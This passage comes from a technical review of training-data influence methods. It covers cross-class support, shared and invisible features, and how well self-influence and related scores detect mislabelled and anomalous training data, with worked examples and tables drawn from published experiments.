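Nobody retrained a model without delimiters to confirm the reversal, but Lee and colleagues tested the effect of timing on another pattern, induction. In induction, a model predicts that a pair of tokens from earlier in a text will repeat, so if "Harry Potter" has appeared, it predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". They trained a small language model several times, each time giving tokens in such patterns four times the usual weight for 500 steps. Extra weight near the start of training delayed the ability or prevented it from forming properly, while extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made it develop sooner than in the unmodified model. The same data can therefore help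 or hurt depending on when it gets extra weight, although this experiment did not involve support between classes.

The most influential kind of text also changes over a long training run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each training example by how far it moves a language model towards its final parameters. Literature had more influence early in training, and scientific and technical text became more influential later.

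### Why a score at the end can miss early support

Training on the dog helps the family-tree network learn about the sparrow sooner, but by the end of training the network can fit the sparrow almost perfectly with or without the dog. The loss on the sparrow is then close to zero in both cases, so leave-one-out retraining shows almost no influence. A gradient dot product at the final checkpoint doesn't detect the dog's earlier effect either.

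TracIn can also miss early support because it sums scores across checkpoints. If a dog image helps the prediction for a cat at some checkpoints and harms it equally at others, its total is the same as an unrelated photograph's. Lee and colleagues point out this risk for all methods that sum over training. The total may still correctly measure whether the dog image lowered the cat's loss overall, but it can't show whether the model learned a feature from the dog that it also used for the cat. Anyone testing the shared-feature hypothesis therefore has to look at each checkpoint's score separately.

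### Which classes share features?

The family-tree data has its shared features built in. For photographs, earlier evidence comes from transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is adapted to another. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trained 7,540 image networks, each on a random half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then replaced each network's last layer and trained only that layer on a target dataset such as CIFAR-10. The influence of an ImageNet class on a target photograph is the average probability of the correct label across networks trained with that class, minus the average across networks trained without it.

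This design isolates the effect of features unusually well because the new last layer doesn't include the ImageNet labels. An ImageNet class can therefore help or hurt the prediction for a CIFAR-10 photograph only through the features the model learned from that class.

Many of the most helpful classes were narrower versions of the target classes. "Tailed frog" helped with frogs, "sorrel horse" with horses, and "ostrich" and "bustard" with birds. These would hardly count as other classes if the two datasets used the same labels. "Starfish" and "rapeseed" are better evidence, because CIFAR-10 contains neither. The photographs that "starfish" helped most had similar shapes, and those that "rapeseed" helped most were yellow-green. Jain and colleagues identified these shared features by looking at the pictures, so the match is only suggestive.

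Shared features can also hurt a prediction. The network often mistook one CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog for a horse, and the class "sorrel horse" had a strong negative influence on the prediction for that photograph. When Jain and colleagues left that class out, the network recognised the dog more often.

They also tested the scores on whole datasets. Removing the most helpful classes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more than removing random classes. The next table gives the best result for each target dataset after removing the most harmful classes. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy after training only on ImageNet classes directly related to the target classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings.

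| Target dataset | All ImageNet classes | Most harmful classes removed | Related classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Car models | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Bird species | 38.4% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Pet breeds | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Flowers | 82.9% | 82.9% | not tested |

For most of the datasets, training on the related classes alone worked much worse than training on all of ImageNet. This suggests that the models also learned useful features from classes with no obvious connection to the target. But the related classes contain far fewer photographs, so some of the difference may come from having less data. Pets are the exception, probably because ImageNet has more than 100 dog breed classes.

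The scores were less reliable for single photographs, even though each estimate drew on thousands of models. Jain and colleagues examined 26 of the pairs in which an ImageNet class appeared to most harm the network's recognition of a particular CIFAR-10 photograph. When they removed the class and retrained, the network recognised the photograph more often in 16 cases, as the scores predicted, but less often in nine.

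*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) looks for shared features inside a single classifier, Inception-v1 trained on ImageNet. It compares 10,000 test photographs with one another using the same covariance of losses as the Bayesian influence function, scaled to a correlation. Even when pairs with the same label were excluded, the photographs most correlated with a given one were more likely than chance to come from a related class. Some shared only a texture, a shape or a colour, such as fluffy coats on different animals. Early checkpoints separated animals from objects, and later ones formed narrower groups such as dogs, the same progression from broad to narrow as in the family-tree network.

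They excluded pairs with the same label because noise in the last layer can make the losses of all photographs with one label rise and fall together, whatever the pictures contain. Adam and colleagues could recover every label from the correlations after only ten sampling steps on an untrained network. A high score between two cats may therefore reflect only their shared label, which cannot explain a high score between a cat and a dog.

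The features that correlated photographs shared also depended on how much the sampled versions could differ from the trained network. The photographs tended to share colours when the pull back to the original parameters was weak, and more often came from related classes when it was stronger. Adam and colleagues describe these correlations as a source of hypotheses, not proof of cause, and did not retrain the network without the related classes.

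### Features people do not see

Two photographs may share a feature that no one can see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

The researchers took an ordinary training photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose another class, such as cat. They changed the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the photograph as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Doing this to the whole training set produced data that looked almost entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this data and tested the network on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

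| Training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs in broader classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because a network that relies on what people see would have an accuracy close to zero. If every altered dog has the label "cat", such a network will call every clean dog a cat. The new network reached 43.7% on ten classes, so the invisible patterns must often have outweighed the visible ones. These invisible patterns were also real features of the classes, since they helped the network classify unaltered photographs.

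The random version is weaker evidence, because the small changes can carry a little visible information about the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a response by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small part of the accuracy. In the fixed version, the visible features point to the wrong class, so leakage matters much less.

Not all adversarial examples work through invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a network could learn nothing useful about clean photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and separates them from examples that do use invisible features. It agrees that networks can learn such features even when the visible ones indicate a different class.

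This means people cannot rule out a shared feature behind cross-class support just because a dog and a cat look nothing alike. But the experiment does not show how often such features explain ordinary support. The researchers planted the patterns and changed the labels to match, so a picture of a dog that supported "cat" was also labelled "cat". An ordinary training photograph of a dog is labelled "dog", so any feature it shares with cats has to support "cat" despite that label.

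### Support from examples with little in common

The helpful dog images in Koh and Liang's fish experiment supported the prediction through contrast between correlated features, which does not fit the shared-feature hypothesis. The network represented some of these images very differently from the test fish, and it could not have learned new features from any of them because Koh and Liang retrained only its top layer.

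The explanations make different predictions, which a researcher could test by following the score during training and by freezing the earlier layers.

| Explanation | How the model represents the two examples | Timing | With the earlier layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | similar in the feature they share | support early, opposition once the model separates the classes | support disappears |
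| Shared rival class | similar | opposition early, support once errors fall mainly on the rival | support can remain |
| Contrast between correlated features | opposed after the curvature correction | support appears as the model refits the other data | support can remain |

Freezing has to start before the model learns the shared feature. If a researcher freezes the layers of a fully trained network, it may already have learned to detect fur from the dog images, and a new last layer will benefit from that whether or not its own training data includes dogs. To show where the feature came from, the researcher also needs to compare separate runs with and without the dog images before the freeze, as Jain and colleagues did.

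## When does a wrong or ambiguous label explain the support?

A training image of a cat mislabelled as "dog" normally works against a "cat" prediction. Training on it makes the model more likely to answer "dog" for similar images, which raises the loss on a test photograph of a cat. This kind of labelling error therefore doesn't normally explain why an image labelled "dog" supports a "cat" prediction.

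### What a wrong label does to the sign

Suppose a model gives a test photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The photograph's residual for the label "cat" is then (−0.30, +0.25, +0.05). The table shows the dot product of this residual with the residuals of two training photographs, each labelled once correctly and once wrongly. If the feature product is positive, as expected for images that share features, the residual product has the same sign as the last-layer gradient dot product.

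| Training photograph | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Recorded label | Residual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | cat | +0.155 |
| cat | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | dog | −0.395 |
| dog | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | dog | −0.065 |
| dog | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | truck | +0.135 |

The cat photograph labelled "dog" is the strongest opponent in the table. It hurts the prediction about two and a half times as much as it would help if it were labelled correctly.

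The sign doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the model gives both images the same probabilities $p$, and their labels are $t$ for the test image and $s$ for the training image, the residual product is

$$\sum_k p_k^2 - p_t - p_s .$$

The sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability, so the product is negative whenever the model's top class is $t$ or $s$. It can be positive only if the model gives a third class the highest probability for both images. For example, with probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.8 for truck, the product is 0.66 − 0.20 = +0.46, because training on either label lowers the probability of truck. But the model has then misclassified the test image, so by this score a mislabelled copy of a correctly classified image never supports the prediction.

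With two classes, a mislabelled copy always opposes the test label, because there is no third class to push down. This also holds for the whole network and after a curvature correction with a positive definite Hessian, because changing a copy's label reverses the direction of its gradient.

The last row of the table is different because the wrong label does explain the support. The training image is a dog labelled "truck", not a mislabelled cat. It lowers the dog score, and "dog" is the main rival of "cat" for this test photograph. With its correct label, the training image would be an opponent.

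These effects shrink as the model fits its wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a wrong label then has a small loss and agrees with the model's prediction. If the model later gave the mislabelled cat a probability of 0.95 for dog and 0.04 for cat, the cat's residual product would shrink to −0.024. The cat would still be an opponent, but probably too weak to appear near either end of a ranking.

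### Flipped digits and chest X-rays

The same signs appeared when Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, deliberately mislabelled handwritten digits. They kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s and trained a small network on these digits. To explain the network's mistakes, they used influence functions with only the diagonal of the Hessian. Positive scores in their paper mark harmful examples, so this report reverses the signs.

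For one misclassified digit, the ten strongest opponents of the correct label were all 9s that the researchers had relabelled as 4s. The ten strongest supporters were all correctly labelled 9s. Averages over all the misclassified digits also separated the relabelled digits from the others. At one cut-off, nearly 90% of the relabelled digits counted as harmful, compared with 0.4% of the others.

Training examples that strongly oppose a test image's label can also be correctly labelled themselves. A network trained on the original MNIST labels classified a 4 as a 2. At least six of the ten most influential training digits were genuine 2s that looked like the test digit and opposed the label "4".

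The results were less clear for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten strongest opponents had flipped labels. Some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts.

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that three flipped images out of ten is still more than chance would produce, but one X-ray is weak evidence. If 20% of all images had flipped labels, about a third of random draws of ten would include at least three flipped images. Only positive labels were flipped, so the overall rate was lower. At 10%, the chance would be about 7%. Across all the misclassified X-rays, flipped images tended to have more harmful scores, but their scores overlapped with those of the unflipped images.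 The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the complex structures in the X-rays, and that computing the Hessian for the last layer alone may have made the scores less reliable.

### When a mislabelled image only seems to help

A mislabelled image can appear to be a cross-class supporter if the model has misclassified the test image. Suppose the model gives a test cat probabilities of 0.30 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.10 for truck, and gives the same probabilities to a training cat labelled "dog". The residual product is −0.44 for the true label, "cat", but +0.26 for the predicted label, "dog". The training image supports the wrong prediction and has the same label as that prediction, so it counts as a cross-class supporter only if someone mixes up the test image's true and predicted labels.

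The test example's label may be wrong. Suppose a test photograph shows a dog but is labelled "cat", and the model gives it probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.85 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The table shows the residual products for training photographs of similar dogs to which the model gives the same probabilities.

| Label of the training dog | Score for the recorded test label, cat | Score for the predicted label, dog |
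|---|---|---|
| dog | −0.215 | +0.035 |
| cat | +1.535 | −0.215 |
| truck | +0.585 | −0.165 |

If the scores explain the recorded label, correctly labelled dogs are opponents and mislabelled dogs are supporters. The dog labelled "truck" is then a cross-class supporter, but it supports an error in the test set. If the scores explain the prediction instead, the correctly labelled dog is an ordinary supporter. It will look like a cross-class supporter if its label is compared with the recorded test label, although nothing is wrong with the training data.

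The rule that Nematov and colleagues proved for AIDE implies that, with two classes, a wrong test label reverses the sign of every score. It also makes the scores larger in magnitude when the model is confident of the true class. Many unusually strong opponents may therefore be a reason to check the test label.

Some scores have no sign to show whether a training example supports or opposes the prediction. A ranking by absolute influence would place the mislabelled cat in the first table (0.395) above the correctly labelled one (0.155), while a score that only compares the images would rank them equally. Both rankings correctly show that the mislabelled cat is relevant to the prediction, but neither shows that it supports the prediction.

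### Tracing errors to influential neighbours

Before researchers adapted influence functions to modern image networks, *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, by Kabra, Robie and Branson, used a score of this kind to find labelling errors. An example's influence on a test input is the difference between the predictions of two classifiers, one trained with the example labelled positive and the other with it labelled negative. The score doesn't use the example's recorded label, so a high score shows only that the prediction depends on how the example is labelled.

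Training two classifiers for every example would take too long, so Kabra and colleagues estimate influence from the set of classifiers that fit the training data about equally well. The distance between two inputs is the share of these classifiers that put them in different classes. This distance is approximately $(1-J)/2$, where $J$ is the influence, so if 10% of the classifiers put two inputs in different classes, the influence is about 0.8. The approximation assumes that the classifiers split about evenly on the training example, which is likely when the example is near the boundary between the classes. A faster version, for classifiers that combine many simple rules, adds up the weights of the rules that treat the two inputs differently.

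The researchers tried this on videos of fruit flies. While marking "body turns", they realised that their definition had drifted and that they had given opposite labels to very similar movements. When the classifier got a frame wrong, they looked up the closest training frames and usually found a mislabelled one among the nearest 20. They removed 95 of the 2,854 training examples and added 125 others.

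On difficult new frames, where the old and new classifiers disagreed, the error rate fell from 80% to 20%. The new classifier missed 17% of turns, down from 83%, though its false-alarm rate rose from 47% to 53%. Some of the improvement may have come from the added examples rather than from removing wrong labels.

Changing a neighbour's label can also fix a prediction even when that label was correct. For 12 other behaviours, Kabra and colleagues took misclassified frames and flipped the labels of the 25 closest training examples that had the opposite label. On a scale where 1 is a confident prediction, the score for "chase" improved by 0.23, compared with 0.06 after flipping random examples. Nobody had established that those 25 labels were wrong. The experiment confirms that the neighbours were influential, but a person still has to check whether their labels are wrong.

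### Ambiguous images that appear everywhere

Images with high scores often have defensible labels. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "class outliers" for training examples that have a high loss and partly resemble another class, so that even a person may find them hard to classify. In a task with dogs and fish, the same few high-loss images appeared as explanations for many unrelated test images. This happened with influence functions, with TracIn, and with datamodels, which estimate influence by training many models on random subsets of the data.

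Barshan and colleagues had already seen the same repetition with influence functions. When one training image supports predictions for unrelated images of dogs and fish, some of that support must come from a different class, but Nematov and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

The next table gives results for explanations that each list ten training examples. Relevance is the average similarity between the test image and its explanation, and overlap is the share of examples that two explanations have in common. Correctness is the share of listed examples that reflect a rule planted in text messages, as in the AIDE experiments.

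| Method | Relevance | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Datamodels | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Relative influence | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Relative influence gave the most relevant and varied explanations but scored far lower on correctness. Nematov and colleagues therefore advise against always removing class outliers, because these outliers can help explain predictions for test images that are ambiguous in the same way.

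One such test image in the AIDE experiments showed a dog and a fish. It was labelled "fish", but the model predicted "dog". The training examples that opposed this prediction suggested that annotators had used "fish" for pictures containing both animals. Another test example, a joke about old ladies with tattoos, was labelled "spam", and its supporters included similar witty remarks with the same label. Labels like these may follow a convention, even if an outsider would choose differently.

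An ambiguous label can oppose a prediction just as a wrong one can. In the antelope case that Yeh and colleagues investigated, photographs that showed an antelope with another animal, but were labelled only with the other animal, were among those that most lowered the antelope score. If the model gives such an image a probability of 0.3 for antelope and 0.6 for elephant, and the label is "elephant", the residual for "antelope" is +0.3, so training on the image lowers the antelope score.

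### How many labels would flip the prediction?

A more direct approach is to look for the smallest set of training labels whose change would reverse a prediction. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, do this for classifiers with two classes and a convex loss. If $f$ is the predicted probability for the test input, changing one training label from $y_i$ to $y_i'$ shifts it by approximately

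$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\left[\nabla L(x_i,y_i)-\nabla L(x_i,y_i')\right].$$

The algorithm sorts the training examples by this estimate and adds up the largest shifts until their total is enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. If a message has a probability of 0.60 for "hate speech", the threshold is 0.50 and the largest estimated falls in probability are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, changing three labels should be enough. Yang and colleagues then retrain the model with the changed labels to check.

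Relabelling an example has a larger effect than removing it because the size of the change doesn't depend on how well the model fits the example. In logistic regression, flipping a label always changes the residual by 1. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, removing the example takes away a residual of only 0.1. In a dataset of loan applications, the algorithm had to change an average of 67 labels, whereas the better of two removal methods had to delete 440 examples.

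In one test, Yang and colleagues flipped 1,000 of 9,632 labels in a hate-speech dataset. A model trained on the altered data classified the harmless sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. Correcting the label of one training example, "TRUTH NO LIE", which had been wrongly marked as hateful, reversed the prediction. The two texts share no words, so a search for similar wording would probably have missed the cause.

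Yang and colleagues' results fall short of their claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can "always" flip a prediction. With word counts as features, their algorithm found a set to relabel for 99% of the hate-speech test examples, and retraining flipped the prediction for 87%. For student essays, the figures were 77% and 40%.

The labels in a minimal set are often correct. The next table gives the average contents of the sets for misclassified test examples after the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels.

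| Dataset | Wrong labels in the set | Correct labels in the set | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 11.6 | 22.9 | 34% |
| Movie reviews | 0.8 | 1.3 | 38% |
| Hate speech | 55.8 | 8.2 | 87% |

For loans, the sets contained hardly more wrong labels than a random selection would. When a set is small, the prediction depends on a few labels. This makes those labels worth checking, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

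### Telling a wrong label from an ambiguous one

The simplest check is to show the image, without its recorded label, to several people. If nearly all of them choose the same other class, the label is probably wrong. If they are divided between two classes, the image is probably ambiguous. One version of CIFAR-10 has about 51 such judgments for each of 10,000 images. When Li and colleagues drew one annotator's answer at random for each image, 5.1% of the answers differed from the standard label. These differences can come from careless mistakes or from images on which people reasonably disagree.

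A high self-influence score cannot replace this check. Zhu and Cangelosi found that many digits with high scores were ambiguous, badly distorted or similar to another class.

Li and colleagues' label-swap audit suggests what the correct label might be. It records how an example's gradient is spread over the network's parameters, ignoring the gradient's size, and compares this pattern with the average for each class. It then relabels the example as the closest other class, recomputes the pattern, and flags the example if the new pattern fits that class better than the old one fitted the recorded class. In 19 sets of experiments with known true classes, the proposed label was correct for a median of 73% of mislabelled examples. An ambiguous image may also fit another class better, so a person should still check whether the original label is wrong or only incomplete.

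Checking examples in pairs can show which of two conflicting labels is wrong. In *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) look for new examples whose recorded label has a much lower probability under the model than the label it predicts. They pair each one with the training example that has the predicted label and most reduces the probability of the recorded label. Suppose a new digit is labelled "5" but the model predicts "3", so it is paired with a training example labelled "3". The new label is probably wrong if the training example really is a 3, but if the new digit really is a 5, the training example may be the mislabelled one.

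When Teso and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels at random, the method detected about 75% of the mislabelled examples, and only about 5% of the pairs contained no corrupted label. These errors were clear-cut, so real datasets may produce more pairs in which both labels are defensible.

The labels of similar training examples can also help show whether a label is wrong or ambiguous. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" but many near-identical pictures are labelled "cat", the "dog" label is likely to be a mistake. If annotators consistently used "fish" for pictures of a dog with a fish, they were probably following a convention. A mixture of labels suggests that the boundary between the classes is vague or, as with the body turns, that the definition changed. But if a misclassified example has many influential, correctly labelled neighbours from both classes, Kabra and colleagues suspect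 that the model lacks a feature to tell the classes apart. If it has no influential neighbours, the training set probably lacks similar examples.

To test whether a label causes the support, a researcher can change the label and retrain the model several times. The dog labelled "truck" in the first table should change from a supporter to an opponent when its label becomes "dog". For an ambiguous image, the researcher can try each plausible label, or split the label between two classes. If the image supports the prediction with every labelling, the choice of label does not explain the support.

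## How well do influence scores find mislabelled and anomalous data?

Self-influence is good at finding randomly flipped labels. It is less reliable for the systematic errors that occur in real datasets, where it has no clear advantage over simpler signals such as the loss. It also misses most anomalous inputs.

### Screening a dataset

To screen a dataset, a researcher first trains a model on all of it, including the wrong labels. The researcher then computes each training example's self-influence and sorts the examples from highest to lowest. A person inspects them in that order, correcting wrong labels until time runs out or errors become too rare to justify the search. The researcher then retrains the model on the corrected data. A second round can help, because a model trained on cleaner labels may expose errors that the first model had fitted.

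The ranking needs no clean reference data, because each score depends only on the example's own loss. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest replacing the final retraining with a single parameter update that would remove the estimated effect of the wrong label and add that of the corrected one. They leave testing this to future work.

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, corrupted 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels and then ranked the photographs by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1% of the corrupted labels. If an inspector had time to check only 10,000 photographs, taking them from the top of this ranking would include about 4,705 of the 5,000 corrupted labels.

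| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20%, inspected | 4,705 | 5,295 | 10,000 |
| Remaining 80%, not inspected | 295 | 39,705 | 40,000 |

Recall is the share of all wrong labels that the inspector sees, here 94.1%. Precision is the share of inspected photographs whose labels are wrong, here 4,705 out of 10,000, or about 47%. If the inspector checked 10,000 photographs in a random order, only about 1,000 would have wrong labels. Correcting all 4,705 would cut the dataset's error rate from 10% to 0.6%. At five seconds per photograph, inspecting the 10,000 would take about 14 hours, compared with 69 hours for the whole set.

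Precision depends heavily on how common the errors are. The inspector in this example sees 94.1% of the wrong labels and 11.8% of the correct ones. If the same percentages held in a dataset with 500 wrong labels instead of 5,000, the inspector would see about 470 wrong labels among 6,300 photographs, a precision of 7.5%. A screening method can therefore have much lower precision on a cleaner dataset even if it separates wrong labels from correct ones just as well.

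Two common measures summarise the results across every possible number of photographs checked. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, and it was 0.970 in this experiment. Average precision was 0.796, compared with about 0.10 for a random order. Average precision gives a better idea of the inspector's experience, because even a small percentage of 45,000 correct labels is a lot of photographs.

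The score in this experiment was not quite the self-influence defined earlier. The researchers took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layer and computed

$$\phi(z)^{\top}Q^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the gradient of the network's output and $Q$ is the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the training set plus a damping term. Statisticians call this quantity leverage. It is large when few other examples have gradients in the same direction. A photograph doesn't change when someone flips its label, so the score can find random flips only if the gradient depends on the recorded label as well as on the picture.

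### Random flips

Researchers have used this test since 2017, when Koh and Liang introduced it to modern classifiers. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of spam and ordinary emails. Checking the emails in order of self-influence uncovered the flipped labels sooner than checking them in order of loss or at random. Pruthi and colleagues later changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, replacing each with the wrong class to which a trained model gave the highest probability. TracIn found more of the changed labels than influence functions or representer scores did.

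More recent scores have improved on only some of these methods. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the MNIST digits at random, trained a small network and ranked the digits by self-influence under f-INE, their test based on variation during training. f-INE's recall differed from TracIn's by only 0.05%. On average, it was 3.83% higher than that of influence functions and 13.85% higher than that of TRAK, which treats the network as approximately linear and compresses its gradients.

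On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, f-INE was again comparable to TracIn, and it beat TRAK by 10.21% and influence functions by 14.04%. TRAK therefore did better than influence functions here, the reverse of their order on the other dataset. TracIn, the simplest of the four methods, was not clearly behind on either dataset.

Influence scores can change with the order of the training data. Panda and colleagues trained a network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence score when the network saw it earlier and a much lower score when it saw it later. This affected influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, while f-INE selected examples more consistently. Someone who can inspect only a few examples could therefore see different ones from one run to the next, which is another reason to average scores over several runs.

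On real data, the highest-ranked examples are not all labelling errors. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST digits, without adding any errors, and examined the top 20 by eye. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Two images labelled "3" looked more like malformed 8s, and one labelled "2" was barely legible. The ranking is useful for choosing images to inspect, but some of these images have no label that every reader would accept. Zhu and Cangelosi also proposed the method, and they made these judgments themselves without a blind comparison with other digits.

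### Is influence better than the loss?

Self-influence and the loss often produce similar rankings, and the formula for the last layer shows why. With two classes, the gradient dot product of an example with itself is

$$I_{\text{GD}}(z,z)=2(1-p)^2\,\lVert f\rVert^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label and $f$ is the list of features. The loss is $-\ln p$. Both scores rise as $p$ falls, so they rank examples identically if all the feature lists have the same length.

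Loss and self-influence can rank emails differently when their feature lengths differ. Suppose one email has $p=0.1$ and a squared feature length of 1, and another has $p=0.4$ and a squared length of 9. The first email has the higher loss (2.30 against 0.92), but the second has the higher self-influence (6.48 against 1.62). Whether this difference helps find wrong labels depends on whether long feature lists go with wrong labels in the dataset, since they may simply belong to long emails.

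George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, compared self-influence, TracIn and representer scores with detectors based on the loss, the margin between class scores, and several other signals. They trained about three million linear models and ensembles of decision trees on 19 text and tabular datasets. No detector was clearly best, and the distributions of results largely overlapped, which suggests that the best choice depends on the dataset.

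The most consistent detector was AGRA, which is closely related to influence. It computes the cosine between an example's gradient and the average gradient of a random batch that does not contain the example. A low or negative value means that a training step on the example would tend to raise the loss on the batch. AGRA thus measures whether an example is, in this report's terms, an opponent of other training examples on the whole. The cosine divides out the gradient lengths, which dominate self-influence.

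George and colleagues did not tune every method fully, so their comparison may understate how well some of them work. In their tests, detectors built on linear models mostly led to better final classifiers than those built on decision trees, and detectors found errors more reliably on datasets where the underlying model classified well. Researchers may therefore gain more by improving the model than by using a more elaborate influence score.

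A detector's AUROC was only mildly correlated with the test loss after filtering, so better detection did not reliably produce a better final classifier. On most datasets, relabelling the least trusted 10% of examples produced a better final model than relabelling a random 10%. Automatic deletion was harder to get right because someone has to decide how much to delete. When George and colleagues chose that amount using a clean validation set, filtering usually helped. When the validation labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels, deleting nothing appeared to be the best setting in most cases, and filtering brought no improvement. Most detectors also removed examples from small classes more aggressively than examples from large ones.

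### Systematic errors are harder to find

Self-influence can miss systematic labelling errors. A randomly flipped label usually conflicts with what the model has learned from other examples, but systematic errors can be consistent with one another. Suppose an automatic rule labels every message containing "prize" as spam, including messages from a school about its prize-giving. If there are many such messages, the model learns the rule and would predict the wrong label for any one of them even if that message were left out of training, so self-influence stays low.

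George and colleagues tested this difference by labelling the same datasets in two ways, once with random errors and once using sets of imperfect rules. Filtering usually worked worse on the rule-based errors, and a method's performance on random errors showed no clear correlation with its performance on rule-based ones. A high score in the standard test, which uses randomly flipped labels, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a dataset with real errors.

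Some of the difference in difficulty may come from the number of errors. In the random version, the researchers gave 30% of the examples a label drawn at random from all the classes. In a two-class dataset, about half of these examples kept their correct label by chance, so roughly 15% of all labels were wrong. The rules mislabelled more examples, about 21% on average across the 15 two-class datasets. This difference in error rates doesn't explain why the two sets of results were nearly unrelated.

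The chest X-ray results described earlier are further evidence of this, because wrong labels in only one direction were much harder to separate there than in the simple digit task. But the two tasks also differed in how well the network could learn them.

### Four signals and five kinds of contamination

In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) tested whether influence scores can find both wrong labels and anomalous inputs. They computed all the scores with TracIn, using only the last layer, and compared four ways of turning them into one number per training example.

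| Signal | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| Self-influence | the example's influence on its own loss |
| Marginal influence | the sum of its influences on a clean validation set |
| Average absolute influence | the average size of those influences, ignoring their signs |
| GD-class | the sum for each validation class separately, then the lowest of these sums |

GD-class is the class-based score of Nguyen and colleagues under another name.

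The image experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with three networks already trained on large image collections. The tabular experiments used Jannis, Forest Cover and Epsilon, with three networks trained from scratch. Myrtakis and colleagues drew a tenth of each dataset, used 80% of that for training and the rest for validation, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In the main experiments they contaminated 10% of the training examples.

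| Contamination | How the researchers made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | flipped labels to any other class | self-influence was the best signal |
| Wrong labels in one class | flipped some labels of one class to one other class | self-influence was much weaker |
| Rare class (tabular data) | removed most examples of one class | found only in Epsilon, which has two classes |
| Foreign images | added one class from another dataset, under an existing label | no signal worked |
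| Corrupted images | changed the brightness or added stripes | no signal worked |

The foreign images, for instance, were pictures of clothing added to the MNIST digits or the CIFAR-10 photographs, and digits added to the pictures of clothing. The rare-class examples have correct labels and uncorrupted inputs, so they are not anomalous in the sense used here. There are just very few of them.

The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For each signal, they flagged as many examples as they had contaminated, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. At 10% contamination, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.10. On Jannis and Forest Cover, which have several classes, F1 scores for the rare class were close to zero, no better than guessing and possibly worse.

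Self-influence found random wrong labels in both images and tables. The signals generally worked better with the pre-trained image networks. Self-influence's F1 score rose with the proportion of wrong labels, which Myrtakis and colleagues varied from 1% to 30%. This is partly arithmetic, as in the earlier example of a cleaner dataset. The same applies to the result for wrong labels in a single class, because flipping labels in only one class also produces fewer errors.

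None of the other signals beat self-influence at finding wrong labels. Marginal influence was the worst of the four.

### How influences cancel

Myrtakis and colleagues attribute the failure of marginal influence to cancellation. A training example can strongly help some validation examples and strongly hurt others, and these effects offset each other in the sum.

An invented classifier with the classes car, truck and dog shows how complete this can be. It gives both a training photograph of a car and a validation car probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and it gives a validation truck 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The example assumes that all the feature products are 1, so the last-layer influence is just the product of the residuals. The table shows each signal when the training photograph is correctly labelled and when it is mislabelled as a truck.

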